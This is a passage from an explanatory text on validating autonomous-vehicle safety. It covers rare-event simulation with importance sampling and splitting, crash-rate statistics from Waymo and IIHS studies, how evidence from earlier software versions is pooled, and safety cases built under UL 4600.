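Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, used this reward to test a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. Torc Robotics, which develops such trucks, supported the work. In the test, a car cuts in front of the truck on a highway while noise distorts the truck's estimate of the car's position. With randomly drawn noise, the truck never collided in 2,000 runs. After training, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6 percent of 300 runs.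 A second method, diffusion-based failure sampling, repeatedly retrains a generative model on the most dangerous noise sequences found so far. It caused collisions in 3.1 percent of 300 runs.

The diffusion method was arguably more informative than adaptive stress testing, which kept finding variations of a similar failure through much less likely noise sequences. However, the truck could not have braked hard enough to prevent four of the nine collisions the diffusion method found. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

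Both percentages measure how well each search had learned to cause collisions, and the researchers did not convert them into a crash rate for normal driving. The 2,000 random runs show only that the failure rate in that scenario is below about one in 670, at 95 percent confidence.

A search can still be very useful during development. Lee also describes a differential version that looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. A developer could use it to compare two checkpoints with almost the same loss.

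### How weighting recovers the true rate

Importance sampling turns a search into an estimate. Let x stand for everything random in a run, such as the other vehicles' starting positions and the choices their drivers make. Let P(x) be the probability of x in normal traffic, and let F(x) be 1 if the policy fails and 0 if it does not. The failure probability is then

p = Σₓ F(x)·P(x)

Now the tester draws runs from a different distribution, q, in which danger is more common. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

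p = Σₓ F(x)·[P(x)/q(x)]·q(x)

The right-hand side is the average of F(x)·P(x)/q(x) over runs drawn from q. The tester can therefore estimate p from N such runs as

p̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ F(xᵢ)·P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Each failure has weight P(x)/q(x), so if q produces a scenario 1,000 times too often, each failure in it counts for a thousandth. The estimate is right on average as long as q can produce every scenario in which the policy might fail.

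The estimate's precision depends heavily on q. The ideal q would produce only failures, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal p, and a single run would give the exact answer. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that testers can't use this q in practice, because they would have to know p already. Practical methods are designed to approximate it.

For example, suppose dangerous cut-ins occur in one run in 10,000, and the policy fails in 1 percent of them and never fails otherwise. The true failure probability is 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million. A tester who simulates only cut-ins gives every failure a weight of 1/10,000. After N runs, the relative standard error is √[0.99/(0.01·N)], which reaches 10 percent at N = 9,900, while ordinary simulation would need 10⁸ runs for the same precision.

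That saving depends on the policy never failing outside cut-ins. If it also fails in two of every million other runs, the true rate is three per million, but the tester still reports one per million with a 10 percent error. Drawing half of 20,000 runs from ordinary traffic makes the estimate correct on average but hardly helps in practice. About 98 percent of the time, those 10,000 ordinary runs contain no failure and the estimate stays near one per million. If they contain one, it has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about 101 per million. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, likewise warns that when q undersamples part of the failure region, the estimate can collapse even though failures have become more frequent.

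Multilevel splitting does not require the tester to choose q. It needs a continuous measure of danger, such as the shortest time to collision during a run, and a series of thresholds L₁ > L₂ > … > L_K, the last of which defines failure:

p = P(below L₁) × P(below L₂, given below L₁) × … × P(below L_K, given below L_K₋₁)

The tester simulates a batch of random runs, discards those below a danger threshold and replaces them with copies of the rest. The tester then makes small random changes to the copies, under rules that keep the mix of runs the same as in normal traffic at that level of danger. These steps are repeated with higher and higher thresholds. If one run in ten passes each threshold, six thresholds are enough to reach failures that occur once in a million runs. With independent samples, about 5,400 runs per threshold, or 32,000 in total, would estimate the failure rate with a relative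 standard error of 10 percent. In practice, more runs are needed because the copies resemble each other.

### Tests on highway policies and openpilot

O'Kelly and colleagues simulated six vehicles on a 2 km stretch of Interstate 80 in California, with the tested policy driving one of them. They trained the other drivers' neural networks on recordings of traffic from the same highway. The search could change the vehicles' starting positions, headings and speeds, as well as 404 weights in the other drivers' network. It used the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of runs, finds the most dangerous ones (the top 1 percent in the main tests), shifts the sampling distribution toward them and repeats. The search ended up boxing in the tested car and making the vehicles behind it 20 percent faster.

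The method produced dangerous events 2 to 20 times as often as ordinary simulation. An event counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a set threshold. For a policy that used laser measurements, 100,000 ordinary runs gave a rate of 20 ± 14 per million at the strictest threshold. The same number of runs from the learned distribution gave 20 ± 9, and a reference set of 1.3 million ordinary runs gave 12 ± 3.

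However, learning that distribution took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs. Ordinary simulation would have been more precise if it had been given those 500,000 runs as well. The method saves effort only if the search takes few runs compared with the estimate, or if the tester can reuse the learned distribution. For a camera-based policy, the researchers cut the search to 20,000 runs and still got up to 18 times as many dangerous events.

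Norden and colleagues applied multilevel splitting to openpilot, the driver-assistance system that Gao and colleagues later tested in AlpaSim. They placed it on a highway in CARLA with five other vehicles and varied the weather and the other drivers' behaviour. Each run lasted up to ten seconds, and a time to collision below 0.1 seconds counted as a failure. Openpilot failed about once every 10,000 runs, or once every 1,250 miles.

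Splitting alone reduced the variance up to tenfold. The researchers then trained a generative model on the failures that splitting had found and used it for importance sampling, which reduced the variance about a hundredfold compared with ordinary simulation. For events more common than one in 1,000, ordinary simulation was more efficient than splitting. The reference value for these comparisons came from about 160,000 ordinary runs. At a failure rate of about one in 10,000, these would contain only about 16 failures, so the reference value has a standard error of roughly 25 percent.

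The figure of 1,250 miles includes near misses and leaves out the human driver who is supposed to supervise the system, so it is not openpilot's crash rate on the road. CARLA also had no radar model at the time, and most cars with openpilot used radar to help detect vehicles.

In one failed run, direct sunlight blinded the camera, and openpilot's vision system correctly gave a highly uncertain estimate of the lead car's position. The planner did not respond cautiously to that uncertainty, and the car accelerated into the one ahead. Testing the vision system or the planner alone would have missed this failure.

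### Traffic that learns when to be dangerous

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), the surrounding vehicles drive normally most of the time, but at selected moments a neural network raises the probability that one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre. Each run's weight is the product, over all time steps, of the manoeuvre's normal probability divided by the probability the network gave it. If a driver would normally cut in with probability 1/10,000 and the network raises this to 1/10, a cut-in multiplies the run's weight by 1/1,000.

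Training such a network is hard because most time steps have nothing to do with a crash and add noise to the learning signal. Feng and colleagues removed those steps, which made up 99.3 percent of the total in one experiment, and connected the critical ones directly. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed on the same task.

In simulated drives of 400 m on a two-lane highway, the tested policy crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 runs in the trained traffic, compared with 0.158 of every million in normal traffic. After weighting, the two methods agreed on the overall crash rate and on the types and severity of crashes. Estimating the crash rate to within 30 percent at 90 percent confidence took 190 million runs in normal traffic and about 91,000 in the trained traffic. The reduction was still about 940-fold for 25 km trips, so the approach is not limited to brief encounters.

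The researchers also drove a real car on two test tracks while the software inserted virtual vehicles around it. The estimates reached the same precision after about 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other. Ordinary testing would have taken more than 20 million runs.

A high crash count can be misleading. In one variant of the training, the network learned from runs it had generated itself and caused more and more crashes as training progressed, but the weighted estimate came out too low. Feng and colleagues avoided this by collecting the training runs with a separate, fixed distribution.

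In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) used a similar method to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulated city traffic. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times their figure for human drivers. Even a tenfold error in the traffic model would leave the system's crash rate far above the human rate. The tests also showed that the system sometimes stopped unexpectedly at roundabouts, which its developers then fixed.

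Their framework separately tests 14 predefined scenarios, such as cut-ins and traffic signals, and Autoware failed at least six. Like results on Bench2Drive's routes, these results do not give a crash rate. *TeraSim* (2025) attributes this limit to all predefined scenarios.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, which presents the newest version of the framework, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also caution against testing only extreme cases. They cite a study in which more than 90 percent of autonomous-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A search limited to extreme cases could therefore miss most of a policy's crashes.

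### When the traffic model is wrong

All these estimates depend on P, the model of normal traffic. In the cut-in example, if dangerous cut-ins occur twice as often as the tester assumed, the true failure rate is twice the estimate. More simulation cannot correct this. If the tester took the frequency from a log with 25 dangerous cut-ins, the frequency has a relative standard error of about 20 percent. Combined with the 10 percent from simulation, the total relative standard error is √(0.2² + 0.1²), or about 22 percent. A million more runs would reduce it only to about 20 percent.

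The usual reply is to fit the traffic model to more recordings, which works well for estimating how often cut-ins occur. If there is one cut-in per 10,000 ten-second stretches, a log of about 2,800 hours would contain about 100. Observing 100 failures of the policy directly would take 100 times as much driving. The tester can also reuse the log for every new version of the policy.

Fitting works less well for the most extreme cut-ins. Liu and colleagues based their cut-in scenario on 11,701 recorded examples. About 117 of those are relevant to a policy that fails in the tightest 1 percent, but only about one is relevant if the policy fails only in the tightest one in 10,000, and the estimate then depends on how the fitted curve extends beyond the data. The frequency of cut-ins can also depend on the policy, because other drivers cut in more often when a car leaves large gaps. O'Kelly and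 colleagues acknowledge that their recordings contain no information about how people behave around autonomous vehicles.

A second reply is sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the calculation under different assumptions. With importance sampling, this takes little extra computation because the tester can often keep the same runs and change only the weights. If the frequency of dangerous cut-ins is plausibly between one in 20,000 runs and one in 5,000, the estimated failure rate ranges from 0.5 to 2 per million. The policy would meet a limit of five per million under every assumption, but whether it would meet a limit of 1.5 depends on the assumed frequency.

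Another option is to assume the worst conditions that a specification allows. Warner and colleagues did this for sensor noise, reasoning that a real sensor that meets the requirement should cause no more collisions than their noise model. This may not hold, because their model adds a separate random error at each time step. A real detector might lose sight of a vehicle for a whole second, which could be worse than a larger error that keeps changing direction.

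Critics also object that an adversarial search can invent behaviour no real driver would show. If a simulated driver swerves into the test car from half a metre away, the crash reveals little about the policy. Testers therefore set plausibility limits. O'Kelly and colleagues restricted how far the search could change the other drivers' networks. Liu and colleagues sorted cut-ins by the braking they required, and their scenario test excluded any that required harder braking than the human drivers in their data had ever managed.

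A traffic model that limits behaviour too strictly leaves out real dangers. Crashes with an alcohol-impaired driver account for about 30 percent of US road deaths, and a model that allows only typical driving would exclude those drivers. Weighting is better for estimating a failure rate. It keeps strange behaviour in the test but counts it in proportion to its probability, although that probability may be little more than a guess.

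These replies do not help with situations the simulator cannot produce. Feng and colleagues modelled moving vehicles and road shape but not, for example, weather or temporary roadworks. A policy that misreads lane markings at roadworks would get the same estimated crash rate as one that reads them correctly. Norden and colleagues accept that no search algorithm can make up for unrealistic graphics or unrealistic models of human behaviour. They still regard real-world testing as the gold standard, though they would use it to confirm results from simulation.

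## The view that crash rates on public roads are the decisive evidence

A crash rate measured on public roads does not depend on a traffic model. Roadworks, drunk drivers and sensor faults occur there at their real frequencies, whether or not an engineer thought to simulate them. On this view, a driverless fleet is safe if it crashes clearly less often per mile than human drivers do in similar conditions.

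In their RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock describe testing self-driving cars in real traffic as perhaps the most logical way to assess their safety. They calculated how many miles this would take and concluded that developers could not drive enough to assess rates of death and injury before putting the cars on sale.

### How many miles a claim needs

Suppose failures of some kind happen independently at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn), which falls to 5 percent when λn is about 3. A fleet that has driven n miles with no failures can therefore claim, with 95 percent confidence, that

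λ ≤ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to 578 million.

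Measuring a crash rate takes far longer than putting an upper bound on it. As in simulation, the precision depends on the number of failures observed. Estimating the rate to within 20 percent with 95 percent confidence takes about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 crashes, or a distance of about 96/λ, where λ is the number of crashes per unit distance. The rate of common crashes can therefore be measured much sooner than the rate of fatal ones.

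| What the fleet has to show, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human one, if it is really 20 percent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

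The last row gives the distance at which a fleet that really is 20 percent safer has an 80 percent chance of proving that it is safer at all. For a human rate λ₀ and a fleet rate λ₁, the formula is

n = λ₁ · [(1.645 + 0.842)/(λ₀ − λ₁)]²

A bigger advantage takes far fewer miles to prove. If the fleet had half the human rate of reported crashes, it would need about 6.5 million miles instead of 65 million.

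RAND also based its conclusion on a fleet of 100 cars. Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 50 million miles by the end of 2024 and, according to Waymo, 271.3 million by June 2026. They averaged about 148 million miles a year over those 18 months, nearly seven times what RAND's fleet would drive. But Waymo collected those miles by carrying the public. If its cars had been dangerous, people would have been hurt while the evidence accumulated. This is the main weakness of treating crash rates as the test for release.

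### Why raw crash counts mislead

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes that involve automated vehicles. Until June 2025, the order covered almost any contact. Human drivers usually have to report a crash only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report it even then. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot, which counted as a crash because the car was automated.

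Comparing federal reports of robotaxi crashes with police-reported human crashes makes automated cars look worse than they are. ABC15's *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* cites an outside firm's count of federal reports, which comes to 3.43 crashes per million miles in Phoenix. Human drivers there have about 4.63 police-reported crashes per million miles, so the robotaxis' crash rate appears to be only about a quarter lower. ABC15 also compares injury crashes alone, and for those the robotaxis' rate is 62 percent lower.

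Crash totals without mileage are even weaker evidence. The L.A. Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports 69 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025. Waymo drove about 5 million driverless miles in Los Angeles in 2024 and about 62 million in the following 18 months, so mileage grew much faster than crashes. Some of the gap between the two may come from the looser reporting rule of June 2025, which left out many minor incidents.

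Comparisons can also mislead when one rate counts crashes and the other counts the vehicles involved. A company's records include every crash that any of its cars was in, so the fair comparison is with the number of human-driven vehicles in crashes per mile, which is about 1.7 times the number of crashes per mile. RAND's figure of 190 per 100 million miles counts crashes, so it is too strict a standard for a fleet.

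### The IIHS study

The most useful independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates, they had 977 incidents. They then excluded those that happened off public roads, involved no real crash or occurred while a human was driving, along with two that had no usable description, which left 736.

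Three researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. At least two of the three had to agree. They counted 80 incidents as reportable and 79 as "maybe", and included both groups, which biases the comparison against the automated cars. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo with nobody in the driver's seat.

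Only Waymo publishes its mileage in enough detail to calculate a rate. Its driverless cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles over 49.96 million miles, while human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million over about 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was therefore 68 percent lower (ratio 0.32, 95 percent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). Both rates exclude freeways, where driverless Waymos did not yet operate.

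Teoh and colleagues gave no intervals for individual cities. Those in the table follow from the crash counts, treating the human rate as exact.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Ratio, with 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.24 (0.16–0.34) |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.65 (0.42–0.96) |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.29 (0.11–0.63) |
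| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 1.03 (0.13–3.74) |

Austin's result rests on two crashes in about half a million miles, and is compatible with a crash rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. The rate in San Francisco is lower than the human rate, but possibly only slightly.

The pooled figure does not seem to be distorted by how Waymo's miles were split between safer and more dangerous cities. If human drivers had driven the same miles in each city at the local crash rate, they would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67 percent fewer.

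The breakdown by type of crash is more uncertain. Waymo's cars rarely ran into the back of another vehicle (ratio 0.09, interval 0.02 to 0.37). They were also hit from behind less often than human drivers, but the interval reaches 1.03, so chance could explain the difference. The ratio for cyclists was 1.19 (interval 0.38 to 3.69), based on only three crashes, which were too few to tell in 2024 whether these cars were safe around cyclists.

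The human driving is also an imperfect match for Waymo's. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. The researchers could not correct for this because nobody publishes mileage by speed limit. The human figures for San Francisco also cover Oakland and other places where Waymo did not operate. The analysis is independent, but the mileage and crash descriptions come from the companies.

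### Waymo's own figures

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is Waymo's peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles. It matched the human data by vehicle type, road type and location. Waymo now applies the same methods to all 271.3 million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
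|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent |

These rates exclude freeways and count crashes regardless of fault. Waymo weights the human benchmarks toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also divides the recorded human rate by 0.68, because people never report 32 percent of those crashes to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo does not adjust the other two benchmarks for under-reporting.

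The choice of benchmark makes a large difference in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues calculated for the wider urban area. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from Waymo's concentration on dense central streets, where crashes are more common. Measured against 1.27, Waymo's own rate of 0.67 would be only 47 percent lower, instead of 90 percent. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because its count includes minor alleged injuries that the IIHS researchers would often have left out. Still, it shows that the claim that Waymo is safer than human drivers is much more secure than the claim that it is 90 percent safer.

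Empty cars may also distort injury rates, because a crash can't injure a passenger who isn't there. In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 Waymos were unoccupied. Waymo responds that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes show a similar reduction. This is a good reason to think that empty seats explain only a small part of the reduction in injuries.

There are still very few serious crashes in the data. If 55 fewer crashes is a 95 percent reduction, about 58 were expected and three were observed. Because a count of three is subject to chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent. Waymo also lists a case as "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time, and with so few cases, reclassifying one or two would noticeably change the estimate.

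Waymo accepts that it has not yet driven enough to draw conclusions from deaths alone. The L.A. Times lists two fatal crashes before July 2026 that involved a Waymo, one in San Francisco and one in Arizona, and a third in Dallas that August. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles away from freeways. At that rate, they would have been in about six over the distance Waymo has driven. If the first two were Waymo's only fatal crashes by June 2026, average human drivers would have had about a 6 percent chance of being in two or fewer over the same distance. This is encouraging, but it just misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

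More miles have settled some of the questions that were open in 2024. Waymo now reports nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected from the benchmark, and 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected. The reduction is smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 reported and 169 expected, and these make up about half of all its injury crashes. In many of them, another driver probably hit the Waymo from behind. Engineers still have reason to investigate them, because a car that brakes unexpectedly can cause such a crash without being legally at fault.

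Critics also object that the average for human drivers is a low standard because it includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agree that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a fleet safe. But in their study, sober, attentive drivers would have to crash less than a third as often as the average driver to match Waymo's rate. Waymo cites a study of 25 million miles, conducted with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90 percent fewer than recent human-driven models.

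### Monitors, remote staff and missing mileage

No other US robotaxi company has a comparable public record. Cruise, which ended its driverless service in October 2023, had 41 driverless crashes serious enough for the IIHS comparison, but nobody can calculate a crash rate without its mileage. The records also depend on honest reporting. NHTSA reached a consent order with Cruise after the company failed to fully report a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

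Tesla's record is harder still to interpret. It opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to monitor the driving, and it withheld from its early crash filings the descriptions that the IIHS method depends on. Journalists have published crash rates per mile for Tesla, but they estimated the mileage themselves, so those rates shouldn't be compared with Waymo's. Small fleets also produce very wide confidence intervals. Five crashes in a million miles would be compatible with any rate from 1.6 to 11.7 per million, a range that includes Austin's human rate of 3.48.

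Operating hours also affect the comparison with human drivers, whose crash rates are generally higher late at night. According to the L.A. Times, Tesla recently moved the closing time of its Austin service from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m., so a fair benchmark for that service would exclude the hours when it is closed.

Monitors also lower the recorded crash rate when they intervene. If monitors prevent nine in ten crashes, a fleet with one recorded crash per 500,000 miles would have one per 50,000 miles without monitors.

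Some developers therefore report disengagements, which occur when a monitor takes over or the system hands back control. Disengagements are much more common than crashes, so a count builds up quickly, but it depends on the monitor's caution as well as on the car. Suppose one company's monitors take over 100 times in 100,000 miles and prevent two crashes. Another company tells its monitors to wait longer, and over the same distance they take over only 20 times but prevent five crashes. The second company has a lower disengagement rate even though its car is more dangerous. A company can also lower its count by testing on easy roads.

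Disengagements are more useful if the developer works out what would have happened without the intervention, as Kalra and Paddock describe developers doing. This gives an estimate of prevented crashes, but the estimate depends on a simulation, so the problem of modelling other drivers arises again.

Even with no one at the wheel, a car's crash rate depends on more than its learned policy. Waymo's cars can request help from a remote employee in confusing situations, and they operate only in areas the company has chosen. Sensors, maintenance and the decision to suspend service in bad weather can all affect the rate, and so can hand-written rules, as in Gao and colleagues' tests of openpilot. A company that copied only Waymo's network therefore could not claim Waymo's crash rate.

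### Do old miles count for new software?

Waymo's 271.3 million miles were driven by many versions of its software. Block and colleagues found with simulated robots that retraining can change how a policy behaves even when its loss barely changes, so critics argue that the count of miles should restart with each new version. Taken literally, this would make it impossible to learn anything about rare crashes, because a developer would replace each version before it had driven far enough.

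Waymo replies that researchers commonly pool versions, and even manufacturers, when they study safety features such as automatic emergency braking. It also points out that recent miles make up most of its total, and about four-fifths of the total does date from after 2024. Pooled data show how the service has performed so far, but not whether the next release will perform as well. Waymo relies on separate tests to approve each release.

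In Waymo's own data, the crash rate appears to change over time. An earlier calculation on its website used 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. The current total is about 80 in 271.3 million, which leaves about 46 in the most recent 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million. The rate roughly halved, and the difference is too large to be chance, although the mix of cities also changed. The pooled rate of 0.29 describes neither period well, and it would be as slow to reflect a deterioration as it was to reflect this drop.

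How much the miles driven by earlier versions matter depends on the type of crash. At the Waymo fleet's recent average of about 2.8 million miles a week, it would take about five weeks without a serious crash to show that a new version has a lower rate of serious crashes than humans, and nearly a year without a fatal crash to show the same for fatal crashes. Showing that a new version is no worse than the previous one is much harder, because the previous one already crashes so rarely. For serious crashes, it would take about 270 million miles without one, which is as far as the fleet has driven in total.

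Bayesian methods offer a compromise by counting old miles at a discount. Suppose earlier versions had x₀ crashes in n₀ miles and the new version has had x₁ in n₁. If the developer gives each old mile a weight w between 0 and 1, and starts with no other information, the estimated rate is

(w·x₀ + x₁)/(w·n₀ + n₁)

Waymo's vehicles had 80 airbag crashes in 271 million miles. If a new version had three in its first 5 million miles, its estimated crash rate would depend heavily on w, the weight given to the earlier data. With w = 1, the estimate is 0.30 per million miles, almost the same as the earlier rate. With w = 0, it is 0.60, with a 95 percent interval of 0.12 to 1.44. With w = 0.1, it is 0.34, with an interval of 0.17 to 0.57. Three crashes are too few to show which value of w is right.

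A developer can base the discount on old miles on how much earlier releases differed from one another. If their true crash rates typically varied by 20 percent, even an unlimited number of old miles can only place the new version's rate within about 40 percent either way. This method is reasonable for a routine update. For a new network architecture or a new set of sensors, the history of small updates is a poor guide, and the weight on old miles should be close to zero.

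Staged release limits the harm while new evidence comes in. The developer first runs the new version with monitors or on a small part of the fleet, and expands only if nothing goes wrong. This works well for serious faults that appear quickly, but poorly for moderate ones. If 5 percent of a fleet the size of Waymo's received an update that doubled injury crashes, the company would need about two years to have a good chance of detecting the increase from injury crashes alone. If the whole fleet received the update, the company would need a little over five weeks, and about ten additional injury crashes would have happened by then.

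More frequent events, such as hard braking or very small gaps, can reveal a change much sooner. If hard braking normally occurs once every 1,000 miles, data from the same 5 percent of the fleet could show a doubling in about half a day. But a version that brakes hard more often may be avoiding crashes that its predecessor would have had, so the developer still has to look at individual cases.

Developers use regression tests to try to catch such changes before release, running the new version through situations that earlier versions handled well or badly. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its own system in each driver's place. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These tests are repeatable and can include events that a fleet would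 encounter only once in many millions of miles. But they cover only known situations, and if developers keep adjusting the software until it passes, the pass rate becomes a less reliable guide to how it will perform in new ones.

A better use of the miles driven by the old version is to find where the two versions disagree. They follow the same path until they first choose different actions, so the old evidence applies directly to every trip on which they would behave identically. But this guarantee becomes useless if even a small share of trips differ. If trips average five miles and the versions diverge on one in 100, the worst case is an extra crash every 500 miles, or 2,000 per million miles. The developer therefore has to examine the trips that differ, and has to simulate what happens after the versions diverge because the old recordings don't show what the new version would encounter.

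## The view that safety needs a structured argument, not a single score

Before releasing an update, a developer may have offline scores, simulated drives, estimates of rare failures and millions of miles driven by earlier versions. All of this evidence has gaps. Offline scores reveal little about how a policy recovers from its own mistakes, simulated traffic is only as good as its model of other drivers, and miles driven by earlier versions may not show how the update will drive. Many safety engineers therefore argue that no single score can justify a release. They want the developer to break "the car is safe enough" into specific claims and support each one with evidence for the roads and conditions where the car will drive. This argument and its evidence make up a safety case.

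Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, is one of the best-known advocates of this view and the main author of UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products. He and William Widen explain in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that the standard requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" argument that a product is safe for a given use in a given environment. UL 4600 took this definition of a safety argument from a British defence standard.

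UL 4600 lists claims that the developer has to support. It does not prescribe particular tests, and it leaves much of the choice of evidence open. For the claim that the car perceives its surroundings well enough, a draft of the standard, examined in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), requires at least the rate at which the system misses real objects and the rate at which it detects objects that are not there. The standard also lists many unusual conditions for the developer to consider.

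Koopman and Widen note that UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards. A risk that looks negligible alone may matter when it is one of many. If a safety case covers 200 hazards and each causes a crash once in 100 million miles, the car will crash about once every 500,000 miles, slightly more often than police-reported crashes happen on US roads.

A safety case must also include reasons to trust its evidence. *Risk Management Core* (2023) separates the primary argument, which connects the evidence to the claim, from the confidence argument, which gives those reasons. Suppose a car stops for 300 dummies on a test track. The primary argument is that if the car stops for dummies, it will yield to people. The confidence argument must show that the dummies look enough like people to the car's sensors.

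According to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), Waymo similarly sets layered acceptance criteria for hazards, covering the system's architecture, driving behaviour and daily operation. A separate Case Credibility Assessment examines whether the argument and evidence are trustworthy. Waymo treats safety at release as an acceptable prediction, and its confidence in that prediction should grow as the cars drive. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company commits to checking after release whether the cars still meet the metrics it used to approve them.

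### One branch of a safety case

Suppose a developer has trained a policy on human driving logs and wants to run it without a driver on lit city streets, at up to 15 m/s, in dry weather or rain. One branch of the safety case could be the claim that, at night, the car yields to pedestrians who are crossing or about to step into the road.

The car first has to detect the pedestrian in time. If it takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 5 m/s², it needs 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 m to stop. On a wet road where it can brake at only 3.5 m/s², it needs about 40 m. The developer therefore needs evidence that the car detects pedestrians from 40 m away on a rainy night, which a good average over all distances and weather would not provide.

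Counting missed frames can also mislead. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 10 percent of frames. If these misses were independent, the chance of missing someone for ten frames in a row, or one second, would be one in ten billion. But the detector may miss a person in dark clothes between two street lamps in all ten. If that happens to one pedestrian in 1,000, the true rate is ten million times higher than that estimate. The developer should therefore count missed pedestrians instead of missed frames.

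Human drivers often fail to yield, and a policy trained on logs of their driving may learn to do the same. It may also have learned the copying shortcut and brake only when the car is already slowing, so the evidence has to include crossings where the car's recent motion varies.

| Evidence | Assumption | Monitoring that could reveal a false assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pedestrians detected from 40 m in night recordings | The people who labelled the recordings found every pedestrian | Count pedestrians whom the laser scanner detects well before the cameras do |
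| Simulated crossings with different speeds and histories | Simulated darkness and walking resemble the real thing | Recreate a sample of real encounters and compare when the car brakes |
| Staged crossings with dummies on a track | The sensors detect dummies and people equally well | Compare detection distances for dummies and real pedestrians |
| Night driving with a safety monitor in the car | The planned service has similar streets, weather and pedestrians | Track the mix of encounters after every expansion |

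The staged crossings aren't enough to support the claim on their own. Even if the car yields in all 300, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a car that met a crossing pedestrian every 20 miles of night driving would fail about once every 2,000 miles. Simulation can supply far more crossings, but they support the claim only if the results carry over to real roads.

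The monitoring in the last column becomes much more useful if the developer sets limits in advance. UL 4600 calls a measurement with such a limit a safety performance indicator, and *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) proposes a reusable way to build these indicators into a safety case. For example, the developer might predict that the car will detect at most one pedestrian in 1,000 too late to stop comfortably. In 5,000 encounters, that allows about five late detections. If there are 15, the developer can conclude, before the car hits anyone, that the prediction is almost certainly wrong, because if it were right, 15 or more would occur by chance in fewer than one in 4,000 sets of 5,000 encounters.

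The developer could then stop operating on rainy nights until engineers fix the detector. Waymo took a similar step in a 2026 recall. According to NHTSA, the company tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps by 20 April while it worked on a permanent remedy.

### Faults that a good crash rate can hide

Waymo's crash rate was already well below the human rate when its cars developed a problem with school buses, and probably also when regulators began asking about gates and chains.

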